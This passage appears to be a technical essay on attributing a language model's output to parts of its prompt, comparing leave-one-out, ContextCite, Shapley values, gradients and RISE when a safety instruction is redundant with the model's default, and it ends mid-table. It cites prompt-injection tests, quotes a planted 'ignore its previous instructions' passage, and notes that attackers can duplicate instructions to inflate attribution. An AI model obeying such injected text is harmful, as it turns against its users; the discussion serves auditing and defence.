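The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the weights and so sets many of them to exactly zero. This suits contexts in which only a few sources matter. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough to fit the weights for a context of 98 sentences about Antarctica. Two sentences accounted for most of the response, and the effect of removing both was roughly the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

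ContextCite works in log-odds, which removes the effect of saturation. On the additive toy, it therefore returns a weight of 4, slightly shrunk by the penalty, whether b is 4 or −2. On the either-is-enough toy with a supportive default, every deletion leaves the log-odds at 4, so the weight is 0.

When the prompt contains two copies and the default gives no support, the log-odds are 4 if at least one copy remains and −4 if neither does. They are always 4 when the first copy is present. When it is absent, they are 4 half the time and −4 half the time, which averages 0. The first copy therefore gets a weight of 4, and so does the second, although leave-one-out gives both of them 0. The table compares the methods, ignoring the LASSO penalty.

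| Situation | Leave-one-out score | Change in log-odds | ContextCite weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, strong default (b = 4) | 0.018 | 4 | 4 |
| Additive, weak default (b = −2) | 2.0 | 4 | 4 |
| Either is enough, default supports refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either is enough, default doesn't, one copy | 4.0 | 8 | 8 |
| Either is enough, default doesn't, two copies | 0 each | 0 each | 4 each |

ContextCite's advantage shrinks as the number of copies grows, because a copy affects the output only when a random deletion removes all the others. With five copies, each gets a weight of 0.5. With ten, only one random deletion in 1,024 removes them all, so a run of 32 deletions will almost always produce no change and give every copy a weight of zero. Shapley values average over deletions differently and need separate treatment.

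Yuan and colleagues found the same splitting of credit in real documents. They ran ContextCite with 128 deletions on a four-billion-parameter model. When the prompt contained a copy of the fact, the listed evidence scored about a third of what it scored without one, and its average rank among the blocks of text fell from 2.7 to 13.0. The combined score of all the passages stating the fact was about the same as the score of a single passage when it was the only one. A third is about what one would expect from the toy model, which gives each passage a half when there are two and a quarter when there are three.

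Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspected that the linear model would fail when many sources contain the same information, and they suggest checking its predictions on deletions that it was not fitted to. This check detects the failure when the copies are in the prompt. With two copies, the linear model predicts log-odds of 6 for the full prompt, whereas the true value is 4. But when the second carrier of the information is the language model's default behavior, a linear model with a weight of zero predicts the result of every deletion perfectly, so the score passes the check even though it doesn't indicate what the instruction could do.

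In practice, log-odds can also understate an instruction's effect on refusal, because ContextCite computes them for one particular response, whereas the toy models concern refusal in any wording. Suppose the exact wording of R makes up 1% of all refusals, with or without the instruction. In the additive model with b = 4, deleting the instruction then lowers the probability of R from 0.009997 to 0.00982, and its log-odds fall by 0.018 instead of 4. The fall is small because the log-odds of an improbable response are nearly the same as its log-probability, which barely changes here. To recover the 4, an auditor would need the odds of refusing in any wording against not refusing, and could approximate them by having the model answer with a single word.

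Tests of ContextCite on prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document, show how much an input's score depends on what the model would do without it. Injections usually ask for something the model wouldn't otherwise do, and ContextCite ranked the injected text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks of one type on Llama-3-8B. In another test, an attack string was meant to make a smaller model, Phi-3-mini, refuse to summarise a Wikipedia article about Tupper Lake, New York. ContextCite attributed the refusal mainly to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire, and the model refused even without the attack string. The string's low score here doesn't show whether it could have caused a refusal on a harmless article.

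### What counts as the same output?

So far, "the output would be the same without it" has meant that a probability stays the same. But most deployed models sample their answers, so two runs on an identical prompt can differ. If the model refused once with the line in place, someone may want to know whether that particular refusal would have happened without it.

One approach is to run the model many times on each prompt and compare how often it refuses. The other is to keep the sampling randomness fixed, which Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) do with the Gumbel-max trick in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*. At each step, the sampler adds an independent random number from a Gumbel distribution to each token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. To find out what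 the model would have written given different text, they make the change and rerun the sampler with the same random numbers.

The method has a property called counterfactual stability. Suppose the sampler picked token A when A had probability 0.6 and B had 0.4. If changing the text raises A to 0.7 and lowers B to 0.3, the sampler will always pick A again when it reuses the same random numbers. A second run with fresh random numbers would pick B 30% of the time, even though the change made A more likely.

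Suppose a single random draw determines whether each toy model refuses. In the additive model with b = 4, replaying the same draws without the instruction turns about 1.8% of refusals into failures to refuse. In the either-is-enough model with a supportive default, it changes none, because removing the instruction leaves the probabilities the same. Independent reruns would reverse about 1.8% of refusals in both models, and only a comparison of overall refusal rates would reveal that removing the instruction caused none of the reversals in the either-is-enough model.

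Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, use the same construction but infer the random numbers from the text afterwards, so they can apply it to existing outputs. They stress that intervening on a model and sampling again gives new outputs, and doesn't show what a particular existing output would have been under the intervention. They acknowledge that Gumbel noise is not the only possible choice, and defend it partly by citing its long use in models of human decisions.

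The choice of sampler matters because samplers with the same probabilities can differ in whether removing the line changes a particular answer. For example, a model might refuse half the time with or without the line. One sampler could flip a coin and refuse on heads under both prompts, while another could refuse on heads with the line and on tails without it. If we remove the line and keep the same coin flip, the answer never changes under the first sampler and always changes under the second. We can't determine which sampler the model has from its outputs, however many we observe, because both refuse 50% of the time on each prompt.

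Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects that the replay method fits neither of the natural ways to understand a language model. In the literal sense, a model runs on a computer and gets its random numbers from a deterministic program, perhaps seeded with the time of day. A literal counterfactual would have to use that program, so its answer could depend on irrelevant details such as whether it was Tuesday or Wednesday. The replay method instead swaps in a different sampler and assumes the model stays the same. In the sense the model's designers intend, the model is genuinely probabilistic, but the replay method represents it as deterministic once the noise is fixed.

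He also objects that the method favours outputs close to the original. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) similarly argues that replaying token-level noise always raises the probability of the token the model actually produced. This is a problem for explanation, which often involves looking for a small change in the prompt that produces a very different output. The bias makes an auditor more likely to find that a refusal would have survived without the instruction. In the additive model with b = −2, about 13.5% of refusals survive a replay without the instruction, compared with 11.9% in independent reruns.

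Beckers's alternative is to run the model on the other prompt. He proves that if we represent the model as a nondeterministic causal model, its counterfactual outputs under a different prompt have the same distribution as its actual outputs when given that prompt. Anyone with access to the model can sample from that distribution. He regards the replay method as a useful complement, since biasing outputs toward the original can reduce the number of samples needed for some comparisons. His view suits an audit of an instruction, where the refusal rate matters more than whether any one refusal would have changed. But under either method, removing a redundant instruction makes no difference in the either-is-enough model with a supportive default.

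### Is zero the right answer?

Some researchers would not want to rescue it. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, argue that an explanation should give a part of the prompt credit only for information that the rest of the prompt doesn't supply. Otherwise, repeating a claim makes it look as if several independent sources had supported the output, and an attacker can make a planted instruction look important by copying it. Their method, RISE, scores each unit of the context by its conditional mutual information with the output:

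I(Cᵢ; T | C₋ᵢ) = average of log [ p(T | Cᵢ, C₋ᵢ) / p(T | C₋ᵢ) ].

Here Cᵢ is the unit, C₋ᵢ is everything else in the context, and T is the output. The formula measures how much better someone who knows C₋ᵢ could predict the output after also learning Cᵢ. RISE then divides each unit's value by the total for all units.

The formula resembles the leave-one-out score but averages over many contexts and outputs. In one set of tests on GPT-2, an early language model, RISE and a version of leave-one-out had identical average results on both measures reported. Saturation also affects RISE. If the instruction in the additive toy is present half the time, its mutual information with refusal is about 0.33 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when b = −2 and about 0.006 when b = 4. A line that appears in every prompt has zero mutual information with any output, even if the model always follows it,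 because its presence never varies. The analyst has to vary the line to get a nonzero value.

Sengupta and colleagues prove that two exact duplicates both get a score of zero, since anyone who knows one already knows the other. Their introductory example doesn't fit this result. In it, someone asks the way to a café. Person A says to walk straight for two blocks and turn left, B repeats the same directions, and C says to take the second right. The person who asked turns left. The paper says a good explanation should credit mainly A and give B almost no credit.

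The paper's formula gives A no credit either. A's directions add no information once B's are known, and C's advice adds none once the others are known. All three score zero, and the normalised score is zero divided by a tiny constant that the method includes to avoid dividing by zero. The formula ignores who spoke first, so it doesn't favour A. To credit A, a score would have to add the units in order and credit each for what it contributes beyond the earlier ones. Such a score would give all the credit to whichever of A and B spoke first.

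The same difficulty affects two of the paper's other claims. The first is that adding a redundant unit leaves the scores of the original units unchanged. This fails when the new unit exactly copies an informative one, because the original's score drops to zero. The second is that a safety instruction should have the same importance however often it is repeated. RISE can give a single copy a positive score, but when the instruction appears five times word for word, it gives each copy zero.

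A score of zero is still the correct measure of how much predictive information would be lost by dropping that unit and keeping everything else. Someone trimming a long prompt needs this measure, provided they drop one unit at a time and recompute the scores after each deletion. In the café example, dropping every unit with a score of zero at once would leave no directions.

Yuan and colleagues separate the question of which passage the model read from two others that people often confuse with it. Removing one passage tests whether that passage is necessary, and removing every passage that states a fact tests whether the answer depends on the fact being in the document. Neither test identifies which passage the model read, and *Cited but Unused* (2026) makes the same criticism of using deletion to find where a claim came from. When training has made a safety line redundant, an auditor can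 run only the first test, because the other copy is in the weights.

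## Do Shapley values and gradients give a redundant input more credit?

Leave-one-out misses an instruction that appears twice, because it tests each copy with the other still in place. Shapley values address this by also testing the effect of adding each input to smaller prompts, down to the empty one. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1951 for cooperative games, in which players earn a joint payoff. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes each player's value as an estimate of the player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random."

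For a prompt, the players are the inputs. A value function v gives a number, such as the probability of refusal, for every subset of inputs that could remain in the prompt. The Shapley value of input i among n inputs is

φᵢ = sum over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where S ranges over all subsets of the other inputs. The fraction is the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before i in a random order. In other words, we add the inputs to an empty prompt one at a time, note how much v changes when i arrives, and average over every possible order.

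### Two copies of an instruction

Suppose a model refuses (v = 1) if the prompt contains at least one of two copies of "refuse requests of type X", and complies (v = 0) if it contains neither. The first copy added raises v from 0 to 1, and the second changes nothing. Each copy comes first in one of the two orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Leave-one-out gives each copy 0 because it measures only the change in v when that copy is added last.

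In an example from *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025), which traces outputs back to passages in long prompts, someone asks when the second season of *Andor* comes out. One passage gives the date as April 22, 2025. Another, of the kind an attacker might plant, tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and output that same date. Deleting either passage alone leaves the answer unchanged, so an investigator who relied on leave-one-out could miss the planted one. If either passage alone is enough to produce the answer, each has a Shapley value of half the total.

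Shapley values also handle many copies better than ContextCite. In the either-is-enough toy model without a supportive default, ten copies together raise the log-odds of refusal by 8. Each copy has a Shapley value of 0.8 but a ContextCite weight of only 0.016. The Shapley value is larger because a given copy is added before the other nine in one order out of ten, which is far more often than random deletions remove all nine.

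Shapley values take a lot of computation. An exact calculation needs v for every subset, and a prompt with 98 sentences has about 3 × 10²⁹ subsets. Researchers therefore sample random orders, each of which takes roughly one pass through the model per input. Wang and colleagues report that this works poorly with few orders and requires a great deal of computation with many. They also argue that averaging dilutes the informative cases, so their method averages only the largest changes, for example the top 20%. With ten copies, this would raise each score from 1/10 of the total effect to 1/2, and the scores would add up to five times the total effect.

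An input can also have a Shapley value of 1/2 without being redundant. If the model refuses only when two different lines are both present, whichever line is added last gets all the credit, so each line again averages 1/2. Deleting either line would stop the refusal, whereas deleting one of the two copies would change nothing.

### When the default already supplies the content

Suppose the model refuses by default. Then v = 1 for every subset, including the empty prompt. Adding either copy never changes v, whatever the order, so both copies get a Shapley value of 0.

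We could treat the default as a third player that can be present or absent like the copies. Then v is 0 only when all three are absent, and whichever is added first gets the full credit. Each comes first in two of the six orders, so each gets 1/3. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility also gives 1/3 each here, although it differs from the Shapley value when all the causes are necessary.

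| Situation | Leave-one-out, each copy | Shapley value, each copy | Shapley value, default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default doesn't support refusal | 0 | 1/2 | Not a player |
| Default supports refusal and is always present | 0 | 0 | Not a player |
| Default supports refusal and can be removed | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

An auditor usually can't fill in the last row, because attribution methods delete text and run the same weights on every subset. Trinh and colleagues criticize all four methods they tested for this.

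The result is more general than this example. Shapley values satisfy a condition called efficiency, which means they sum to v(all inputs) − v(no inputs). In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that most additive methods likewise aim to divide the difference between a prediction and a baseline. If the baseline is the model's output without the inputs in question, the method can distribute only what those inputs add to default behaviour. In the auditor's case, that total is only about 0.018, and dividing the line into ten sentences or adding nine paraphrases of it would not increase it much.

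The scores must sum to a fixed total, but individual scores can still be large if they have opposite signs. For example, the additive toy model with a default of b = 4 could also include a permissive line that lowers the log-odds of refusal by 4. The refusal probability is then 0.982 with neither line, 0.9997 with only the refusal line, 0.5 with only the permissive line, and 0.982 with both. The probability is the same with both lines as with neither, so the scores sum to zero. But the refusal line adds 0.018 if it is added first and 0.482 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0.25, and the permissive line's is −0.25. The refusal line gets a substantial score because its Shapley value includes its effect when the permissive line is already present and counteracting the default.

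The total also depends on the unit. Measuring in log-odds again restores the refusal line's score to 4 in the additive model, but the total in the either-is-enough model with a supportive default stays at zero.

Some methods do report the default, but separately from the inputs' scores. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which explains a prediction as a base value φ₀ plus one score for each input. With the empty prompt as the starting point, SHAP would give the auditor's model a base value of 0.982 and the line a score of 0.018. Readers can tell from these two numbers that the default left the line little to add, but they can't tell this from a ranking of the inputs alone.

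Random sampling can also distort Shapley scores. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, point out that the guarantees of Shapley values assume deterministic inference. If the auditor recorded one sampled answer per subset as 1 or 0, the model would fail to refuse the empty prompt about once in 56 runs, and the line would then usually get a score of 1 by chance. The auditor can avoid this by using the probability of refusal for v.

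### Gradients at a saturated point

Gradient methods measure how quickly the output changes when an input changes slightly. They take little compute, because a single backward pass gives the gradient for every input. Text doesn't vary continuously, so for language models researchers take gradients with respect to the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. Wang and colleagues describe a version that adds up the sizes of the gradients over all the tokens in a passage. They found such methods less accurate than those based on deletion.

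In the additive toy model, let s vary continuously from 0 (no instruction) to 1 (the instruction is present). The gradient of the refusal probability p with respect to s is w × p(1 − p). With w = 4 and b = 4, p is 0.9997 at s = 1 and the gradient is 0.0013. This is smaller than the effect of deletion, which is 0.018, because the curve is flatter at s = 1 than anywhere else between 0 and 1. With b = −2, the gradient at s = 1 is 0.42.

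Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output is 1 higher than at x = 0. Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

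In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. Its average is 1/2, and multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the whole change in output. Integrated gradients always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

DeepLIFT, the method in Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, addresses the same problem by comparing each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. It passes these finite differences back through the network in one backward pass, while integrated gradients typically need 20 to 300 gradient calculations. Shrikumar and colleagues motivate it with a small network that has two redundant inputs, which computes

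y = min(1, i₁ + i₂).

When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves y at 1, and both gradients are 0. But y rises from 0 to 1 as the inputs move from a reference of (0, 0) to (1, 1). Along the straight line between those points, both gradients are 1 until the inputs reach 1/2 and 0 after that, so integrated gradients give each input 1/2. DeepLIFT's basic rule does the same.

The fix works because the reference removes both copies at once, but it doesn't help with content in the weights. Suppose training adds a constant of 1, so that y = min(1, 1 + i₁ + i₂). The output is already 1 at the reference and stays there, so both methods give both inputs zero credit. With a constant of 1/2, the inputs could raise the output by only 1/2, and each would get 1/4. Shrikumar and colleagues state that DeepLIFT never assigns importance to bias terms, which are constants of this kind. A disposition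 to refuse is unlikely to be a single constant, but it is also part of the function rather than one of its inputs.

For a single input, completeness makes the score equal to the effect of deleting that input. Integrated gradients therefore give the instruction in the saturated toy model a score of 0.018. This is 13 times the gradient, but the auditor could get the same number by deleting the instruction and comparing the probabilities.

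Redundant inputs in a prompt don't always share credit equally, either. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values give each input 1/2. They call a preference between the two methods "somewhat subjective." The corresponding function for redundant inputs is max(x₁, x₂). With the same values, integrated gradients give the stronger input 3 and the weaker one 0, as if the stronger had preempted the weaker, while Shapley values give them 2.5 and 0.5.

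### Choosing a different baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the model's output is close to zero, so that the scores divide up the output itself. A black image often works for an image classifier. But for the auditor's model, deleting the line gives a baseline output of 0.982. The auditor could instead start from a prompt that tells the model to comply with requests of type X. If the model obeys, the total to be explained is close to 1, but the score then compares the instruction with its opposite rather than with no instruction. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to decide what they want to measure differences against, and both comparisons are useful in an audit.

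Credit also depends on how a method simulates absent inputs. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with conditional expectations, meaning the average output given the inputs that are present. Suppose lines A and B always appear together, in half of all prompts, and the model follows A and ignores B. Seeing B guarantees that A is present, so the expected output rises from 0.5 to 1 whichever line we learn about first. Each line therefore gets 0.25, even though the model ignores B. If we instead fill in absent lines independently of the lines present, A gets 0.5 and B gets 0. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree only when the inputs are statistically independent. Deleting text avoids the problem because B can then appear without A.

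Research on vision-language models, which take both images and text, has used the default itself as the reference. Asked about the colour of bananas that are visibly not yellow, such a model may answer "yellow" anyway. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, measure how far each part of the image and each word of the question moves the answer toward or away from the one the model gives without the image. Their value function is

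v(S) = KL(p_text ‖ p_∅) − KL(p_text ‖ p_S),

where KL is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, p_text is the text-only answer distribution, p_S is the distribution with only the inputs in S, and p_∅ is the one with none of them. They combine the scores into one number that is higher when the text pulls the answer toward the default and the image does little to override it. On a benchmark designed to test this bias, they sorted the answers of nine models into ten equal groups by this number. Accuracy was 96% in the group with the lowest bias and 15% in the group with the highest.

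This method can show that an image overrode the default, but not that the model used an image that matched it. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues treat an image that is neutral or reinforces the default as no evidence that the model used it, and their formula gives the image almost no credit. A model that uses an image of a yellow banana to answer "yellow" would be hard to distinguish from one that ignores the image.

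### Is reading an instruction the same as being moved by it?

If deletion scores can't show that a model uses a redundant line, attention weights might. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer updates a token's representation with a sum of information from other positions, and the attention weights set how much each position contributes. Information moves between positions only through attention, so weights of practically zero on a line in every layer would be good evidence that the model doesn't use it.

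Large attention weights are weaker evidence. They show that a layer gathered information from the line, but later layers may not use it, and the same information may also arrive by other routes. Sengupta and colleagues warn that attention weights can mislead because they don't capture every influence among the parts of a context. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues object that adding up attention over an image or a text doesn't attribute a prediction to its inputs.

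Attention and deletion can disagree. Suppose one attention step puts 0.4 of its weight on each of two identical copies of an instruction and 0.2 on everything else. Attention weights must add up to 1, so if we delete one copy and nothing else changes, the other copy's weight rises from 0.4 to 0.67. The instruction's total share falls only from 0.8 to 0.67. Deleting either copy therefore barely changes the result, even though both had substantial attention. Attention can't show the default's share, because the default is in the network's weights rather than at a position in the prompt.

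Scores based on hidden states, the vectors a model computes at each position, have a similar limitation. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) stores each context token with the hidden state just before it. To explain a response token, it finds the stored states most similar to the state that preceded that token, and the corresponding context tokens vote on what comes next. In its Shapley calculation, v(S) is 1 if the tokens in S vote for the token the model produced. This method avoids random sampling and can credit a passage whose content the model already knew. Trinh and colleagues found that these scores changed only slightly when they trained a model on the relevant material.

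But v here describes the vote, not the model's output. A passage can score well because it resembles the response, even if deleting it would not change the output. The method also suits copied facts better than instructions, because only context tokens identical to the response token can get a positive score. The line "refuse requests of type X" has few words in common with "I can't help with that", so it would get little credit for a refusal that it fully caused.

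A model must read a line to follow it, but reading it is not enough. The model could represent an instruction accurately and then act against it. It could also represent the instruction and comply with it even if it would have acted the same way without it. Usama and Chang's classifier identified the type of system prompt from a model's activations, which shows that the information was present but not what depended on it.

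### Scoring the redundancy itself

Shapley values give two inputs 1/2 each, whether the inputs are copies of each other or work only together. Jansma (2025) tries to separate such cases in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* by dividing causal influence into three kinds. Unique influence belongs to one input, redundant influence is available through either, and synergistic influence requires changing both together.

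The influence of a set of inputs is the largest difference in average output between any two ways of setting them. For two inputs, the redundant part is the smaller of their individual influences. Any influence an input has beyond that is unique, and the rest of the pair's joint influence is synergistic. Suppose the model refuses if either of two lines is present, and each line independently appears in a share p of prompts. Adding or removing one line changes the output only when the other is absent, so each has an influence of 1 − p. Their joint influence is 1. The redundant part is then 1 − p, the unique parts are 0, and the synergistic part is p.

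If refusal requires both lines, the redundant part is p and the synergistic part is 1 − p. The two cases therefore look different when p is near 0 or 1, but identical when p is 1/2. Even two copies have mostly synergistic influence if they appear in almost every prompt, because stopping the refusal requires removing both. If the default supports refusal in every test, all three parts are zero, so the method can detect redundancy with the default only if the default also varies.

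Jansma also applied a signed version to a small language model that scores the sentiment of sentences, appending words to 25 openings such as "this movie is". The words in "horribly bad" had strong redundant influence, since both are negative. "Not bad" showed strong synergy, and in "really bad" the negative influence came uniquely from "bad". The number of parts grows from 4 for two inputs to 18 for three and 166 for four. Jansma puts the practical limit at about five inputs, so an auditor would have to divide a long system prompt into a few blocks.

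Sufficiency-based explanations list every minimal set of inputs that would produce the output. Suppose line A says "refuse requests of type X", line B says "treat type X as type Y", and line C says "refuse requests of type Y". If the default gives no support for refusing, the minimal sets are {A} and {B, C}. The list shows that A is enough alone, B and C work only together, and no line is indispensable, since none is in both sets. This approach resembles the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. Jansma shows that a variant of the decomposition can recover such lists.

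With a supportive default, the only minimal set is the empty one. This shows that the model needs none of the lines, which a column of zeros leaves unclear, but it doesn't show whether A would be enough without the default. The minimal set also depends on what counts as producing the output. In the additive model with b = 4, the empty prompt is sufficient if we require a 95% chance of refusal. If we require 99%, it is no longer sufficient, and the refusal line becomes both sufficient and necessary.

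In the worst case, finding every minimal set means testing every subset of the prompt. Ten sentences can have up to 252 minimal sets, and twenty can have up to 184,756. Wang and colleagues describe a faster test, which puts each passage in the prompt alone and measures the probability of the output. It needs only one run per passage and gives full credit to both copies of an instruction, but it misses B and C because neither works alone. When the default is strong, it also gives passages too much credit, whereas leave-one-out gives them too little. In the additive model with b = 4, the refusal line alone scores 0.9997, and an irrelevant sentence about the weather scores 0.982.

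## What do experiments show when the model already knows the context?

We could set the default by hand in the toy models, but outsiders rarely know exactly what training put into a real model's weights, so Trinh and colleagues added the knowledge themselves. They computed attribution scores for a model, trained it on half of the material in its prompts, and computed the scores again.

### Teaching a model half of its prompt

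To build the WMDP-Cyber++ dataset, the researchers started with two collections of documents and the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. They fine-tuned each model on one collection, continuing its training on that text, and held out the other. For each of 1,987 questions, they searched both collections for relevant passages, which OpenAI's GPT-4o rated. They kept the best three from each collection, shuffled the six, and had GPT-4o join them into one readable document. Each passage has a label recording whether it came from the training collection.

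The training added a lot of knowledge. Without any context, LLaMA3-8B's accuracy rose from 42.2% to 76.6%, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 53.8% to 96.8%.

Trinh and colleagues tested AttriBoT, ContextCite and TracLLM, which rely on the probability of the response, and TokenShapley, which relies on hidden states. To judge them, the researchers used four measures:

- **Quality on the original model.** They took the passages that a method ranked highest and computed two shares. One is how much of the accuracy gained from the full context comes back when the prompt contains only those passages. The other is how much of the gain disappears when those passages are removed. The measure is the geometric mean of the two.
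- **Agreement.** They compared a method's ranking of the passages before and after fine-tuning. Identical rankings get 1, and the top places count most.
- **A combined score**, the harmonic mean of quality and agreement.
- **Source labelling.** They converted each method's scores into guesses about whether a passage's content came from the prompt or the weights, and counted the correct guesses.

Agreement between the rankings was low for every method.

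| Method | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Scores after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 | Fell |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 | Fell |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 | Fell |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 | Barely changed |

Two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.33 on average, so several of these values are close to chance. The low agreement is striking but harder to interpret as a result, because a noisy method would produce it even if the model had learned nothing. Fine-tuning the same model on unrelated text and measuring how much the rankings change would be a useful control. The fall in the scores themselves is easier to explain, since we would expect it if the context is redundant with the weights.

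The quality measure also detected redundancy within the prompt. On Qwen3-32B before fine-tuning, ContextCite's top passage alone recovered 57% of the gain from the full context, yet removing it lost only 7%. TracLLM's top three passages recovered the whole gain, and removing them lost 44%. Trinh and colleagues explain that the remaining passages can supply the same information. The figures for LLaMA3-8B look less reliable because, for three of the four methods, every share is a multiple of one eighth after rounding, as would happen if the full context had produced only eight more correct answers than no context.

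### Why source labelling was close to chance

Half of the passages came from each collection, so guessing would label 50% correctly. The best result was 52%, from TokenShapley on LLaMA3-8B. The rules for converting scores into labels were crude. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a passage counted as "from the prompt" if it received more than an equal share of the total positive score. But on the two smaller models, a better cut-off would not have helped, because the scores separated the two kinds of passage no better than chance at any threshold.

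I think the design accounts for much of this failure. Trinh and colleagues counted labels only for questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly with no context and the original model answered incorrectly. On those questions, the fine-tuned model can choose the right answer without any of the six passages. Even the passages from the collection it never saw are redundant, because it can already give the answer they support. A method that measured the effect of deletion perfectly would therefore be unlikely to score the two kinds of passage differently. The result shows that these scores can't reveal where a passage's content came from, but not whether they could separate learned from new material when the answer depended on the new material.

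Fine-tuning is also an imperfect stand-in for the original training. A common fact may appear thousands of times in pretraining, in many different contexts. Here the models were trained on a narrow collection for three rounds using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. Trinh and colleagues used fine-tuning because they couldn't control or inspect what the public models had already learned, and they suggest repeating the test with other ways of fine-tuning. The original models already answered 42% to 54% of the questions unaided, so the "before" condition included some prior knowledge. The jump in accuracy shows that the models learned to answer the questions, but it doesn't show that they learned each passage labelled as known.

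A more basic dispute is whether a passage's score should change once the model has learned its content. Trinh and colleagues hold that a faithful score shouldn't, because the passage still contributes to the answer. This makes sense for someone choosing which evidence to keep for readers, who can't check the answer against a passage that was dropped because the model already knew the fact. But for someone who wants to know what deleting the passage would do, the score should change, because the effect of deletion has changed. By that standard, the methods worked well. On TyDiQA, a set of questions in several languages, ContextCite's scores for LLaMA3-8B correlated at 0.97 with the actual effects of deleting various combinations of sources.

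Trinh and colleagues also want a method to distinguish content in the prompt from content in the weights. A single score can't do this if it must also stay the same regardless of what the weights contain. They recommend that future methods report two quantities, one for the passage and one for the weights. That would require a way to vary, or at least estimate, the weights' contribution.

### Deleting the documentation

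Sometimes the second copy of the information is outside the model's weights, where researchers can delete it. In their study of context files for coding agents, Gloaguen and colleagues also tested files that the agents wrote themselves after exploring a code repository. The average success rate was 0.5 percentage points lower with these files on 300 tasks from popular repositories, and 2 points lower on 138 tasks from less popular ones. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.87 and p = 0.37), but the files raised costs by 20% or more.

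Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that the generated files mostly repeated documentation the agents could already read. To test this, they let the agents write the files, then deleted the repositories' documentation and example code before giving the agents the tasks. Without the documentation, the generated files improved the success rate by 2.7 points on average. They also did better than developer-written files, which had done better than the generated ones when the documentation was present.

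This is a contingency test under Halpern and Pearl's definition, because the researchers set the documentation to "absent" and then compared success with and without the file. They deleted the documentation after the agents wrote the files, because deleting it earlier would have left less in the files and so altered both sources at once.

The 2.7-point gain is small, about four tasks out of 138 per agent, and could be partly noise because each agent attempted each task only once. It is about the size of the non-significant gain from the developers' files in the main experiment. The test without documentation also left out Claude Code because of its cost. With the documentation in place, Claude Code's success rate had fallen by 8 points with generated files, which accounts for the whole average drop on those tasks. For the other three agents, the published success rates imply an average change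 of about +0.2 points. The fair comparison is therefore between +0.2 points with documentation and +2.7 without it, which suggests redundancy but doesn't firmly establish it.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* gives a different explanation for a similar null result. It covers 288 evaluated runs of two agents, Claude Code and Codex, each with no context file, with the full file in every prompt, or with a set of notes to consult when needed. Under these conditions, in that order, Claude Code passed 53.3%, 55.6% and 55.6% of its runs, and Codex passed 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%. The paper also examines attempts that narrowly failed. In one, the task required refreshing a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. In another, the agent knew the relevant rule from the code but applied it incorrectly. The paper concludes that the agents lacked implementation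 skill rather than facts that a context file could have supplied.

As a check, the author reran two of these near-misses on both agents, 36 runs in total. The real context file never got an agent to pass a task it had been failing. On the one task where results varied, Claude Code passed two of three runs with no file, one of three with the real file, and none with the notes. The study is small, and its own simulation showed that 17 tasks with three repeats would detect a true 30-point effect only 57% of the time.

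Redundancy can explain why an agent still succeeds without the file, which is compatible with lack of skill being the reason it fails when the file is present. The second study didn't delete the repositories' other documentation, so its results don't show whether the successful runs relied on information that the file repeated. In the failed runs, the file was irrelevant to what the agent was getting wrong, so deleting more documentation wouldn't remove this reason for a null result.

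### "Let's think step by step"

An instruction can also be redundant if the model would do the same thing without it. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks the model to write out its reasoning before answering, often with the phrase "Let's think step by step." Many recent models do this without being asked. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) found that such prompts were of little help to small models, which often began with "Let's break this down into steps" when given only the question.

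The effect of the phrase depends on how the model usually responds. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on three models using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Question only | With the phrase | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 2.3 | 0.18 |
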